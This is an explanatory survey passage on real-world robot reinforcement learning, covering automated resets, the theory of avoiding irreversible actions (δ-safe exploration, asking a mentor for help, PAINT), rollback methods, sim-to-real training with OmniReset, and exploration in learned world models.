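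Even two simple tasks can be hard to chain together. In *Practice Is Not Free*, a low-cost arm used policies trained on demonstrations to move a cube from a table to a tray and back. The policy for putting the cube in the tray succeeded in 10 of 10 separate tests but failed all five attempts when it first ran in the loop. With the arm returning to its usual pose before each attempt, as in *CRONOS*, the policy succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts over 51 minutes of practice. The policies were frozen, so these figures measure the practice loop, not learning.

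### Resets by code and by a second robot

In *ENPIRE*, coding agents (language models that write and run programs) build the resets. For each task, the agents first use feedback from people to write limits on where the robot may move, a test for success and a reset routine. In one task, a robot plugs a graphics card into a motherboard. To reset it, the program finds the card and the slot in the camera image, grips the card, checks the force on the gripper, pulls the card out and carries it to a waiting position. After this set-up, the agents run experiments and improve the robot's policy without human help.

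The fleet had eight stations, each with two arms. One station took about five hours to learn to push a T-shaped block into place, and eight took two hours. Inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes took more than an hour and a half with one station and about 40 minutes with eight. The paper reports success rates of 99%, but these shouldn't be compared directly with FIND's 71.9%, because a robot may retry up to eight times within an attempt. If eight tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of tries would reach 99%. Real retries aren't independent, since the robot can react to its last failure, and the ability to recover is valuable in itself.

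All three coding agents tested solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two of them failed on real robots. The agents ran on models released before June 2026. Objects moved less predictably on the real robots than in simulation, and friction varied between attempts and machines.

In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm protects and resets a small humanoid that is 56 centimetres tall and weighs 3.4 kilograms. The arm holds it by elastic ropes attached to the humanoid's shoulders while it walks on a treadmill that adjusts to its pace. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard on the ropes, the treadmill stops and the arm lifts it back up.

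The humanoid began with a walking policy from simulation and doubled its speed after 20 minutes of real practice. During training, the arm supporting it with ropes gradually lowered itself by 2 centimetres to give less support. A humanoid that trained with constant high support improved quickly but did badly once the arm was lower, because it had learned to rely on the ropes. Hu and colleagues designed the lowering schedule by hand for this task.

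The humanoid also learned to swing from the ropes in less than 15 minutes, starting with no learned policy. Only its hips, knees and ankles could move, and both legs had to make the same movements.

### Hours, help and hidden supports

The table puts the main experiments side by side. The results use different measures, so they can't be ranked.

| Experiment | Robot time | What the robot started with | Human help during practice | Result |
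|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayDreamer, walking | 1 hour | No skills | Moved back from the edge, number not given | From lying on its back to walking |
| DayDreamer, arms | 8 and 10 hours | No skills | No count given | 2.5 and 3.1 objects a minute |
| MEDAL++ | 30 hours per task | 100 demonstrations per task | About one reset an hour | From 4–26% to 46–62% on the three harder tasks |
| ReBound | About 6 hours | Scripted recovery, no driving skill | Placing the car and changing batteries | 2.0 metres per second |
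| ENPIRE, pins | Over 1.5 hours with one station | Scripted resets and success tests | None after set-up | Nearly 100%, with retries |
| FIND | 6 hours | Pretrained model and 400 demonstrations | 30 interventions | From 55% to 71.9% |
| Tether | 26 hours | At most 10 demonstrations per task | 5 interventions | Over 1,000 successful attempts recorded |
| Robot-Trains-Robot, walking | 20 minutes | Policy from simulation | No count given | Speed doubled |

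Much of the help the robots get comes from the physical set-up, which a count of human interventions leaves out. Hoses, bins and a treadmill kept things within reach. The objects were mostly hard to break, such as cubes, balls and pieces of cloth. ENPIRE's grippers could apply only a limited force, so a misplaced part made the robot stall instead of breaking something. Hu and colleagues chose their humanoid partly because it was light and robust enough to train unattended.

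Judging success takes preparation too. The cube detector in *Practice Is Not Free* needed three corrections. At one stage, a cube that the arm was carrying could appear in the camera image to be already in the tray. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (*Physical AI*, 2026) concludes that autonomous collection scales only when both resets and success labels are reliable. It gives the example of QT-Opt, in which seven arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours. Resetting and labelling were easy there because the arms were grasping from a bin, but they would not be easy for a task like washing a cup.

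### How much exploration is left?

Few of these robots had to discover how to do a task on their own. FIND assumes its pretrained model already has some skill at every task, so reinforcement learning refines existing behaviour. MEDAL++ uses demonstrations to make exploration easier, and Tether repeats demonstrations in new positions.

The clearest cases of learning from scratch are DayDreamer's robots, ReBound's driving policy and the swinging humanoid. All except DayDreamer's arms had a reward that changed gradually with speed, posture, force or distance. The arms had a sparser reward, but it came at two points in a short sequence of grasping and dropping. None of these rewards was as hard to reach as the one in Go-Explore's shelf task.

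The shelf task would also need far more practice than these robots had. DayDreamer's first arm took two actions a second, or about 58,000 in eight hours. Go-Explore's exploration used up to 350 times that many frames, even though it could return to saved states.

More robots could close part of that gap, and recent work with large pretrained models has used groups of robots. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared their experience across eight tasks and reached an average success rate of 95%, but the training data included human interventions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this kind of training to as many as 96 robots without further expert demonstrations, though people might still have to reset the scenes.

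*ALOE* (2026), another method for improving pretrained robot models, still depends on human supervision and names automated resets as the next step. *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025) reports 900 successes in 900 attempts across seven real tasks, after training that began with human demonstrations. It also describes reset and recovery as remaining bottlenecks.

### Has the reset gone, or has it moved?

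Most of these experiments still use resets but automate them. A hand-designed controller does the resetting in ReBound, a program does it in ENPIRE, and a second robot does it in Robot-Trains-Robot. In MEDAL++, the robot learns to do its own resets, with a person as backup. FIND and Tether come closer to doing without resets, but only because people chose tasks that prepare the scene for one another. DayDreamer's walking robot came closest. It needed only a flat floor and occasional help when it reached the edge.

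Automating resets can still save a lot of work. If a person needs 20 seconds for each reset, an automatic routine that takes eight hours to set up makes up that time after 1,440 resets. ENPIRE can spread the setup time over eight stations. The saving is smaller when every new task needs another routine or training schedule. A reset routine also handles only the failures that its designers or coding agents planned for.

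Training a humanoid to walk under an arm also doesn't make it any better at recovering from falls. If it falls somewhere without the arm, it needs either a learned way of getting up or a person to help it.

### Rare damage and ordinary homes

These runs are too short to measure rare accidents. If a robot practised for 120 hours, the combined length of the four MEDAL++ training runs, and never broke anything, its true breakage rate could still be as high as one every 40 hours, at 95% confidence. For a robot that practised at home for eight hours a day, that would be one every five days. Most of the experiments report how often people had to help, but not how often parts wore out or objects broke. Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of learning wear out hardware and may require repairs.

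A home would also change in ways that a laboratory usually doesn't. One of DayDreamer's arms had trained after sunset, and its performance collapsed when the rising sun cast sharp shadows across the scene. It recovered after about five hours of further learning. Those hours of poor performance did little harm because the arm was moving a soft object between two bins, but an arm moving cups on a kitchen counter could have broken some.

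Lei's method also trained a robot that made orange juice in a shopping mall for seven hours without a failure. That is good evidence of reliability outside a laboratory, but the robot was using a skill it had already learned. A robot that explores has to try things it cannot yet do, and somebody has to decide which of those are safe. AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposes tasks for robots, has a filter for unsafe proposals. According to the same survey that describes QT-Opt, the filter rejected only 17 of 31, so people still had to supervise the robots.

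## Can an agent know in advance which actions cannot be undone?

A robot faces two doors that look identical. One leads to the room where it is supposed to work, and the other opens onto a lift shaft. In world A the shaft is behind the left door, and in world B it is behind the right one. The robot has to open a door, but it cannot tell from anything it has seen which world it is in.

The robot has the same information in both worlds, so it must follow the same rule in both. Suppose the rule is to open the left door with probability p. The robot then falls with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the robot's chance of falling is at least 1/2. A better learning algorithm would not help, since the robot gets its first evidence about the doors by opening one.

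With any kind of reset, the robot could fall once and then choose the other door. Without a reset, it can avoid the risk of falling only by leaving both doors shut, if the task allows that, and then it never gets into the room.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and groups earlier theory by how it avoids the problem. Much of that theory assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, as UCRL2's guarantee does by assuming a finite diameter. Other work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe, or lets it ask for help. A less obvious approach is to judge the agent only from its current state. By that standard, the robot at the bottom of the shaft is behaving perfectly, because every action available to it is equally useless.

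### Exploring only where a return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel give the agent a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. They call an exploring policy *δ-safe* if there is a return policy such that

average of P(the return policy leads from S_T back to s₀) ≥ δ

where s₀ is the home state and S_T is wherever the agent happens to be when someone recalls it, at a random time T. The average covers both the possible environments and everything that might happen before the recall. If a helicopter flies with δ = 0.98, somebody can end the flight without warning and expect a safe landing 98% of the time.

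The same action can belong to a safe plan and to an unsafe one, so a list of forbidden actions, though simpler, would not be enough. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing. Going over and back once is safe at δ = 0.98, but a plan with a hundred crossings has a 37% chance of success.

An agent also needs to know which route leads back, not just that one exists. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent is certain that it could return from a state, but the route goes through one place in half of the possible environments and through another in the rest, so the agent would have to choose between them without knowing which was right.

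Averaging the possible environments into a single model also fails. Suppose the gate behind a robot is either permanently unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push has a 50% chance of opening the gate, so a robot that keeps pushing seems certain to get home, even though its real chance is only 50%.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore check a stricter condition that is easy to compute. They plan with the averaged model but subtract a penalty wherever an action's outcome is uncertain. In one small test, the true risk of getting stuck was 20% and the method estimated it at 40%, so it can reject actions that are safe enough.

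They tried this on a simulated rover, using real height data from a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover had learned about the terrain after 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in the entropy of its height map.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
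|---|---|
| No safety rule | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. Safety and exploration don't always conflict where there are traps. The most productive setting still accepted a 30% chance of no return, and a safety level of 1.0, which requires a guaranteed return, was impossible on this terrain. The level also applies to each plan separately, and the rover made a new plan after every step, so small risks could add up over a long trip.

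The rover could recognise a crater in advance because it started with pictures from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and could measure heights from a distance. The robot facing the two doors has no such information. If it considers both worlds equally likely, each door gives it a 50% chance of return, so with δ above 0.5 it leaves both shut. That is sensible, but it depends on the robot's belief. If the designers had wrongly told the robot that the left door was 99% safe, it would open that door.

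*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) needs less computation for a similar guarantee. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from states already known to be safe and works outwards, using its measurements to infer which further moves are safe. The outside information is the set of safe starting states and an assumption about how safety varies from state to state.

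### Agents that have to try everything

Leaving a door shut means accepting that something good may be behind it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that cannot accept this because of the guarantee they offer. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate,

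V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as time goes on, with probability 1. Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the value of continuing with the agent's policy π, and V*(h) is the best value that any policy could achieve from that point. The robot at the bottom of the shaft passes this test, so the guarantee sounds modest. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with this guarantee will nevertheless end up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated".

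The proof starts by showing that the agent has to keep trying every course of action. Suppose it tries one ten times, with poor results, and never tries it again. Another possible environment is identical up to this point, but the eleventh try there brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, so it would behave the same way in both and miss that reward, which would break its guarantee. It therefore has to try an eleventh time, and by the same reasoning a twelfth.

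One of the actions an agent keeps trying may be dangerous. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000, and approaches zero as the tries continue.

The argument depends on an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, under which the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. An agent that already had such a reward could stop exploring without losing anything. The assumption is mild for most practical tasks, and the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review try everything even without it.

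The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The theorem is that any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself. But a robot arm bolted to a padded table, with a limit on the force it can use, may never have had a way to destroy itself, in which case the theorem holds without the arm being harmed. Cohen and colleagues concede the same about a chess program. The theorem also has no timescale, so the destruction it predicts could be centuries away.

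The argument depends mostly on requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment, including those where the eleventh try leads to paradise. An agent that treats such environments as unlikely can stop trying. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% chance that the moment will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the outset, and never again unless it gives a reward, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the moment will never come, so another try is worth at most 0.455 and the agent stops.

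This agent might be wrong and miss a large reward. Cohen or one of his co-authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. If destruction remains possible, a designer therefore has to give up the guarantee of eventual optimality, and can then build an agent that weighs the risk of exploring against the benefit.

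### Asking people where the point of no return was

People can often recognise an irreversible state even if the agent can't. Xie and colleagues propose PAINT, an algorithm that uses their knowledge but asks them few questions.

Suppose the cup-handling arm has worked for 25,000 steps since its last reset and the cup is now behind the table. A person looks at a picture from step 12,500. If the cup was still within reach, the mistake came later, and the next picture is from step 18,750. If the cup was already gone, the next picture is from step 6,250. Each answer halves the number of steps left to search, so at most 15 questions identify the first irreversible state. The answers also label all 25,000 steps, since only the states before that one were reversible. T steps require about log₂ T questions, so 200,000 steps require 18.

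PAINT uses these labels when it learns the value of actions. An action that leads to an irreversible state gets the fixed value

(R_min − c) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward the environment gives and c is a small extra penalty. With R_min = 0, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the value is −10, while every action that keeps the agent out of traps is worth at least 0 if it can stay out of them afterwards. PAINT also trains a classifier on the labels. When the classifier gives the current state less than a 50% chance of being reversible, the agent asks for a reset, so nobody has to watch it all the time.

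| Simulated task | Resets | Questions | Questions per reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug | 80 | 1,021 | 13 |
| Inserting a peg | 124 | 2,083 | 17 |
| Running, for a cheetah that can flip over | About 750 | 8,748 | 12 |

In the mug and peg tasks, the agent needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. At ten actions a second, that would be 83 hours of practice with a reset about every 50 minutes. The number of resets also levelled off as training went on.

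Like early aborts and RSA, however, PAINT has to encounter traps before it can avoid them. Eighty resets matter little in a simulator, but in a kitchen they could mean dozens of broken mugs. PAINT also lets the agent act at random for a while after it has asked for help, which gives the classifier more examples of irreversible states. In a maze with trenches, the agent learned less efficiently without this step, but a real robot lying on its side would probably do better to keep still.

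The classifier can also make mistakes in both directions. If the agent does not meet any traps until late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as safe and delay the call for help. In the maze, it marked everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places that the agent could easily leave. This helped the agent by reducing the area it had to search, but it would hinder an agent that was meant to explore.

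Xie and colleagues prove a limit on the harm that classifier errors can do. If the error is at most e in every state, the learned policy's value falls short of the best by at most

2e(R_max − R_min + c) / (1 − γ)²

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a shortfall of more than 200 when the error is 1%, although the best possible total reward is 100. The bound becomes informative only when the error is below about 0.5% everywhere, which is hard for a neural network to achieve in unfamiliar situations.

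### Learning from the order of events

Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues found a way to estimate reversibility without asking anyone, in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). Whole cups appear before broken ones in the agent's experience and never after them. A cup on the left of the table can come before or after a cup on the right. *Learning to Undo* describes how the method turns this into a score for two states, s and s′:

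(times that s′ came after s) / (times that both appeared, in either order)

If a cup was whole before it was broken in all 20 recordings that contained both states, the score, which is the fraction of recordings in which one state came first, is 1, and the change is probably irreversible. If the cup was on the left before it was on the right in 11 of 20 recordings, the score is 0.55, and the change is probably reversible. A neural network learns to estimate these scores from pairs of states, and the agent can then avoid actions whose score is too high.

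The order of events depends on the agent's habits as well as on the world. If an arm always carries the cup from the table to the shelf and never brings it back, the action will score 1 even though it is reversible. *Learning to Undo* raises this objection and adds that a fixed time window can miss returns that take longer. There is no formal guarantee on how much reward the agent loses while it learns. When Xie and colleagues extended this method with a rule for requesting resets, it needed significantly more interventions than PAINT, although it needed no labels.

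The outside information here is a record of past events that includes irreversible ones. An agent can learn from it that breaking a cup cannot be undone only if the record shows a cup breaking and that cup looks enough like the new one. If no one has yet opened either of the two doors, the record contains no order of events from which the agent could learn whether opening them can be undone.

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) is about robots that have already learned some skill from recorded data and improve it through further practice. Its method, FARL, uses data from earlier failures, a world model and a recovery policy to help the robot avoid failures that would require a person to step in. FARL reduced these failures by 73.1%. The paper also introduces FailureBench, which adds such failures to existing simulated tasks so that researchers can measure how often a method causes them.

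A robot that would have needed rescuing 100 times would therefore still need it about 27 times. That reduction helps a lot if each rescue means picking up an object, but it is not enough if a single failure would destroy the robot. The recorded failures also do damage, but one robot can supply them for many others, or people can stage them with cheap objects.

### Handing the risky decisions to a mentor

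A mentor can tell the agent about a danger without anyone having to encounter it. For example, the person supervising a robot may know where the lift shaft is.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee in response to their own theorem. Mentee never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to a mentor. They prove that it does this less and less often, and that its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's from the same position.

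Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But the proof does not guarantee survival, because Mentee may draw the wrong conclusion from what it has seen and choose a fatal action while using its knowledge rather than exploring.

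An agent could avoid actions that cannot be undone by taking an action only in states where it has seen a mentor take it. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent by Kosoy that does this and works when the number of states is limited. A robot may never be in exactly the same state twice, so it needs a way to apply what it learned from the mentor to similar states.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances. They assume *local generalisation*, which means that advice from one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

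|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action in that situation. The constant L limits how fast the advice can worsen as the distance between x and x′ grows.

This assumption alone is not enough to keep an agent safe. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, chosen by a separate coin toss, so advice about one section doesn't help in any other. The other action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so local generalisation holds with L = 1. An agent that acts a million times and asks its mentor 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, although its mentor would certainly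 have survived. In general, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The solution is to also assume that the mentor follows a rule simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn. If the mentor grips light cups gently and heavy cups firmly, the agent has to learn only one dividing line, whereas the coin tosses create thousands.

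The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor. It seldom predicts wrongly, and when it acts on a wrong prediction, the same action was right in a similar situation, so the added risk is small. The algorithm requires closer matches for longer planned runs. As the run length grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions it asks about approaches zero.

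That result covers only survival. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends it to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment with irreversible changes and no resets. They compare the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state but acts in a separate run. If a robot falls down the shaft, its loss therefore includes everything the mentor earns afterwards. If the risk of this is small, so is the expected loss. With at most 1 point per step, a 1% chance of disaster in a million steps reduces expected reward by at most about 10,000 points.

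The number of questions and the loss of reward both grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million steps would need about 32,000 questions if n = 1. A robot arm with six joints and a cup that can be anywhere on the table is closer to n = 10, which would mean about 534,000 questions, or more than one for every two actions. The share would fall to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is "only barely sublinear". They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the mentor would not have to cover every kind of situation.

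The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and nobody knows how to compute one for camera images. The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, and a person cannot keep up with an agent that acts ten times a second. The agent is also only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as its mentor, so it can still fall down the shaft if the mentor does not know which door hides it either.

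### What does a rollback undo?

The figures in *Learning to Undo* look much better than any of these. Besides its results on CliffWalking, the paper reports 99.9% fewer illegal actions in Taxi, a grid task in which a taxi must take a passenger to the right place. The method combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback.

To estimate reversibility, the program records each state and action and checks whether the agent returns to the same state within K steps. It keeps a running average of the results and reduces the reward for actions that rarely allow a return. After the agent acts, the program rolls the agent back to its previous state if the new estimate of the action's value is much worse than the old one. With the paper's threshold of 3, an action that the agent had valued at −5 triggers a rollback if the new estimate is −15 or lower.

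The paper itself lists this one-step state restore, or an equivalent reset or checkpoint, among the method's assumptions. Tests of the separate parts show how much depends on it. These are the averages per taxi journey:

| Method | Illegal actions left standing | Moves undone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 110.2 | None | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility estimate only | 111.8 | None | −1,686.1 |
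| Rollback only | 0.03 | 110.3 | −551.8 |
| Full method | 0.07 | 111.5 | −567.1 |

The ordinary taxi made about as many illegal moves as the taxi with the full method undid. The full-method taxi had not learned to avoid mistakes, because the program kept undoing them.

The scores give the same impression. Each step loses 1 point, an illegal action loses 10, and a delivery earns 20. The reported numbers of steps, illegal actions and deliveries reproduce the ordinary taxi's score exactly. The same calculation gives −567.1 for the full method if undone moves lose no points at all. If each undone move had received the usual 10-point penalty, the score would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than with ordinary learning.

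The tests also contain nothing irreversible in the sense that matters for a robot. In CliffWalking, an agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start, as it would after an episode reset. In Taxi, an agent that attempts an illegal pick-up loses points and the episode continues.

A physical robot would need a learned return policy in place of the rollback, but it could still compare the result of each action with what it expected and stop as soon as something goes wrong. The reversibility estimate would also work without a simulator, since the agent only has to notice when it has returned to a state. Used on its own, however, the estimate increased falls in CliffWalking by 7.7% and illegal actions in Taxi by 1.4%.

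The program detects a bad action by its result, so none of this helps once the cup has broken. To get a warning before the damage, the robot would first have to try the action on something other than the real cup.

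## Can a simulator or a learned model supply the missing resets?

A robot could avoid permanent mistakes by exploring in a simulator. In defending Go-Explore, Lehman and colleagues saw no reason not to use a simulator's features if only the finished policy has to cope with randomness. This argument seems to fit robots well. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that the danger and the amount of practice involved largely limit reinforcement learning to tasks with an accurate simulator or good demonstrations. If a simulator is needed anyway, a designer might as well use every kind of reset it offers and then copy the finished policy to the robot, a step called *sim-to-real transfer*.

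### Starting from everywhere

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach with a method called OmniReset. In one of their tasks, a robot arm has to pick up a table leg, carry it to a hole and screw it in. The simulated arm begins each attempt in one of four kinds of situation:

- The leg lies somewhere on the table, and the gripper is somewhere in the workspace.
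- The gripper is next to the leg, near one of 1,000 possible grasp points.
- The arm is already holding the leg in the air.
- The leg is at or near its final position, for example partly in the hole, with the gripper next to it.

The program creates the last kind by putting the leg in its final position and dislodging it with small random forces. OmniReset therefore uses the strongest kind of reset, which can set any state. The program avoids physically impossible states by discarding those in which objects overlap and running the simulator for a few steps to let the rest settle.

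PPO then trains on all four kinds of start in equal proportions. The arm first learns to finish the task from near the goal, then from further away, as in Go-Explore's backward algorithm, but nobody sets the order or supplies a demonstration. The arm earns 1 at each step for success and up to 0.1 each for having the gripper near the object and the object near its goal, so the reward is not purely sparse.

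Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each had 100 successful demonstrations. Those methods made some progress when the object always started within a 2-centimetre square, but struggled when it could start anywhere in a 40-by-30-centimetre area. OmniReset reached high success rates in both cases. The comparison did not include Go-Explore or a curiosity method.

The simulated policy reads the exact positions of objects, which a real arm cannot do. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 simulated attempts with realistic camera images and trained a second policy to imitate them. The second policy then controlled the real arm with no further training. At the real arm's pace of about 1.5 successful peg insertions a minute, 80,000 insertions would have taken 37 days without a break.

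| Success rate | Peg in a hole | Table leg | Drawer in its box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, exact positions | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Simulation, camera images | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Real arm, camera images | 85% (35 of 41) | 56% (31 of 55) | 15% (8 of 52) |
| Real arm, first try | 22% | 44% | 6% |
| Real arm, imitating 100 real demonstrations | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The real arm did better than the simulated one with the peg, but the two rates may not be comparable. On the real arm, an attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the arm could drop the peg and try again several times without the attempt counting as a failure. The drawer is the clearest case of poor transfer, because a person had to help 44 times in about 25 minutes.

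### What the builders had to know

OmniReset needs only three inputs from its user: the object to move, its goal and the area where the robot may work. Building a simulator that matched the real arm took much more knowledge. Yin and colleagues needed the shapes of all the objects and the factory calibration file for their particular arm. They measured the friction in its joints and the delay in its motors, which reduced the typical error in the simulated joint angles from about 7 degrees to under 2. They also matched the simulated cameras to the real ones, and varied the masses, friction and lighting during training so that the policy would not rely on exact values.

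They also changed the real workspace to match the simulator. The simulated hole could not move, so they stuck the real one to the table. They put a bracket behind the drawer's box, raised the work surface with layered mats to line it up with the drawer, and hung a lamp above the table to keep the light constant. If the arm pulled a fixed part loose, they left that attempt out of the success rate.

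This work can be worthwhile when a robot will repeat one task thousands of times, but it is harder to justify for a household robot that encounters a new cupboard every week.

### Solutions that work only in the simulator

A policy trained in a simulator learns whatever earns reward there, even if it depends on a mistake in the physics. Yin and colleagues found that modelling the gripper's joints too loosely made its fingers give way like springs, so the policy could exploit movements the real gripper cannot make. They fixed this by linking the joints rigidly. They also halved the range of the simulated wrist, because extreme rotations could trigger a safety stop on the real arm.

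Other solutions were physically possible but too delicate for the real arm. Some policies turned the peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, or by pushing it against the back of the hole, and small differences in timing or contact made these moves fail. Yin and colleagues therefore trained several policies and kept the one that coped best with random errors in its actions. How well a policy coped with these errors was a good predictor of its real performance.

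One of their findings supports exploring in simulation. When they gave the simulated arm realistic joint friction from the start, it explored poorly and often failed to learn. They got better results by removing the friction and motor delay, letting the arm learn the task, then gradually restoring both. A simulator can make exploration easier than it can be in the real world, as long as the policy can adapt afterwards.

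OmniReset handles only tasks in which the arm moves one rigid object to a goal, so its results don't apply to cloth, cables or food. Simulated rigid objects also don't break unless somebody adds a rule for breakage, so a simulated arm can drop a cup any number of times and pick it up whole.

### Places that nobody has modelled

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many real settings the environment is complex and rarely matches a simulator's assumptions. This mismatch matters most when the robot's reason for exploring is that nobody knows what is there.

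A simulator helps an agent discover what it can do with facts that people already have, such as how to screw in a table leg of a known shape, but it cannot supply missing facts about an unfamiliar building. If the simulator's builders don't know which of two identical doors opens onto a lift shaft, the robot cannot learn it from any amount of simulated practice.

### Exploring in a learned model

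A robot can also learn its own simulator from experience. This simulator, called a world model, is a neural network that predicts what will follow each action. Within the model, the robot can return to any remembered situation and try different actions from there without acting in the physical world.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses a world model to plan exploration. Ordinary curiosity methods wait until the agent has reached a state to calculate how surprising it was, and by then the state is already less new. Its agent, Plan2Explore, estimates in advance where it would learn something.

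Plan2Explore first collects a few episodes of random behaviour and trains a world model on the camera images. It then takes moments from its stored experience and uses them as starting points for imagined attempts. As with the curious Sawyer arm, the reward comes from disagreement between five networks, but here the actions are imagined. The reward is the variance of the predictions:

D(s, a) = [(μ₁ − μ̄)² + … + (μ₅ − μ̄)²] / 4

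where μ₁ to μ₅ are the five predictions for action a in state s, and μ̄ is their average. Suppose the networks were predicting how many centimetres a cup would slide. For a familiar push they might predict 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, for a reward of 0.005. For an unfamiliar one they might predict 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, for a reward of 10. After training on these imagined rewards, the exploration policy acts in the actual environment, and the new data improve the world model.

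This reward also avoids the problem of the television with random channels. With enough data, all five networks predict the same average picture, so their predictions no longer differ, even though none of them can predict the next channel.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as standing, walking and running. It explored without being given a task, then learned each task inside its world model once it received the reward function. It performed almost as well as an agent that had received task rewards throughout. But the simulator reset the environment every 1,000 steps, so a million steps of exploration required about 1,000 resets. MoReFree later used the same disagreement reward with very few resets, and DayDreamer's physical robots also practised in a world model.

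Researchers have since used world models to direct other kinds of curiosity. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a world model to guide a robot towards experiences that will improve its vision.

### Wrong predictions in unfamiliar states

The five networks disagree most where they have seen the least data, so curiosity leads the agent to the states where its world model is least reliable. An arm that has only pushed cups around the middle of a table has no data on what happens at the edge. One network may predict that the cup will stop there and another that it will keep sliding. This disagreement makes the push attractive to the agent, which can find out what happens only by pushing the real cup. If that cup falls, the agent can't restore it the way it can restore a cup in its model.

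Errors also build up over an imagined attempt, because each prediction starts from the one before. If each step had a 2% chance of going seriously wrong, only about 36% of 50-step attempts would avoid a serious error.

Networks can agree on a wrong prediction, so an agent that ignores only the predictions they disagree about may still learn from errors. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used four simulated movement tasks to test the type of world model that Plan2Explore uses. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead from unfamiliar states and compared its predictions with what the simulator did after the same actions. The disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error kept growing.

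The probable reason is that the model's predictions drift back to situations like those in its training data. In the cup example, it might predict a fall and then, a few steps later, a cup standing on the table. All five networks would then make similar predictions for that cup, although the real one would be on the floor. Berger and colleagues present the drift as an observation rather than a firm conclusion. They also found that the models consistently overestimated the reward, perhaps because the agent was mostly doing well in the familiar situations.

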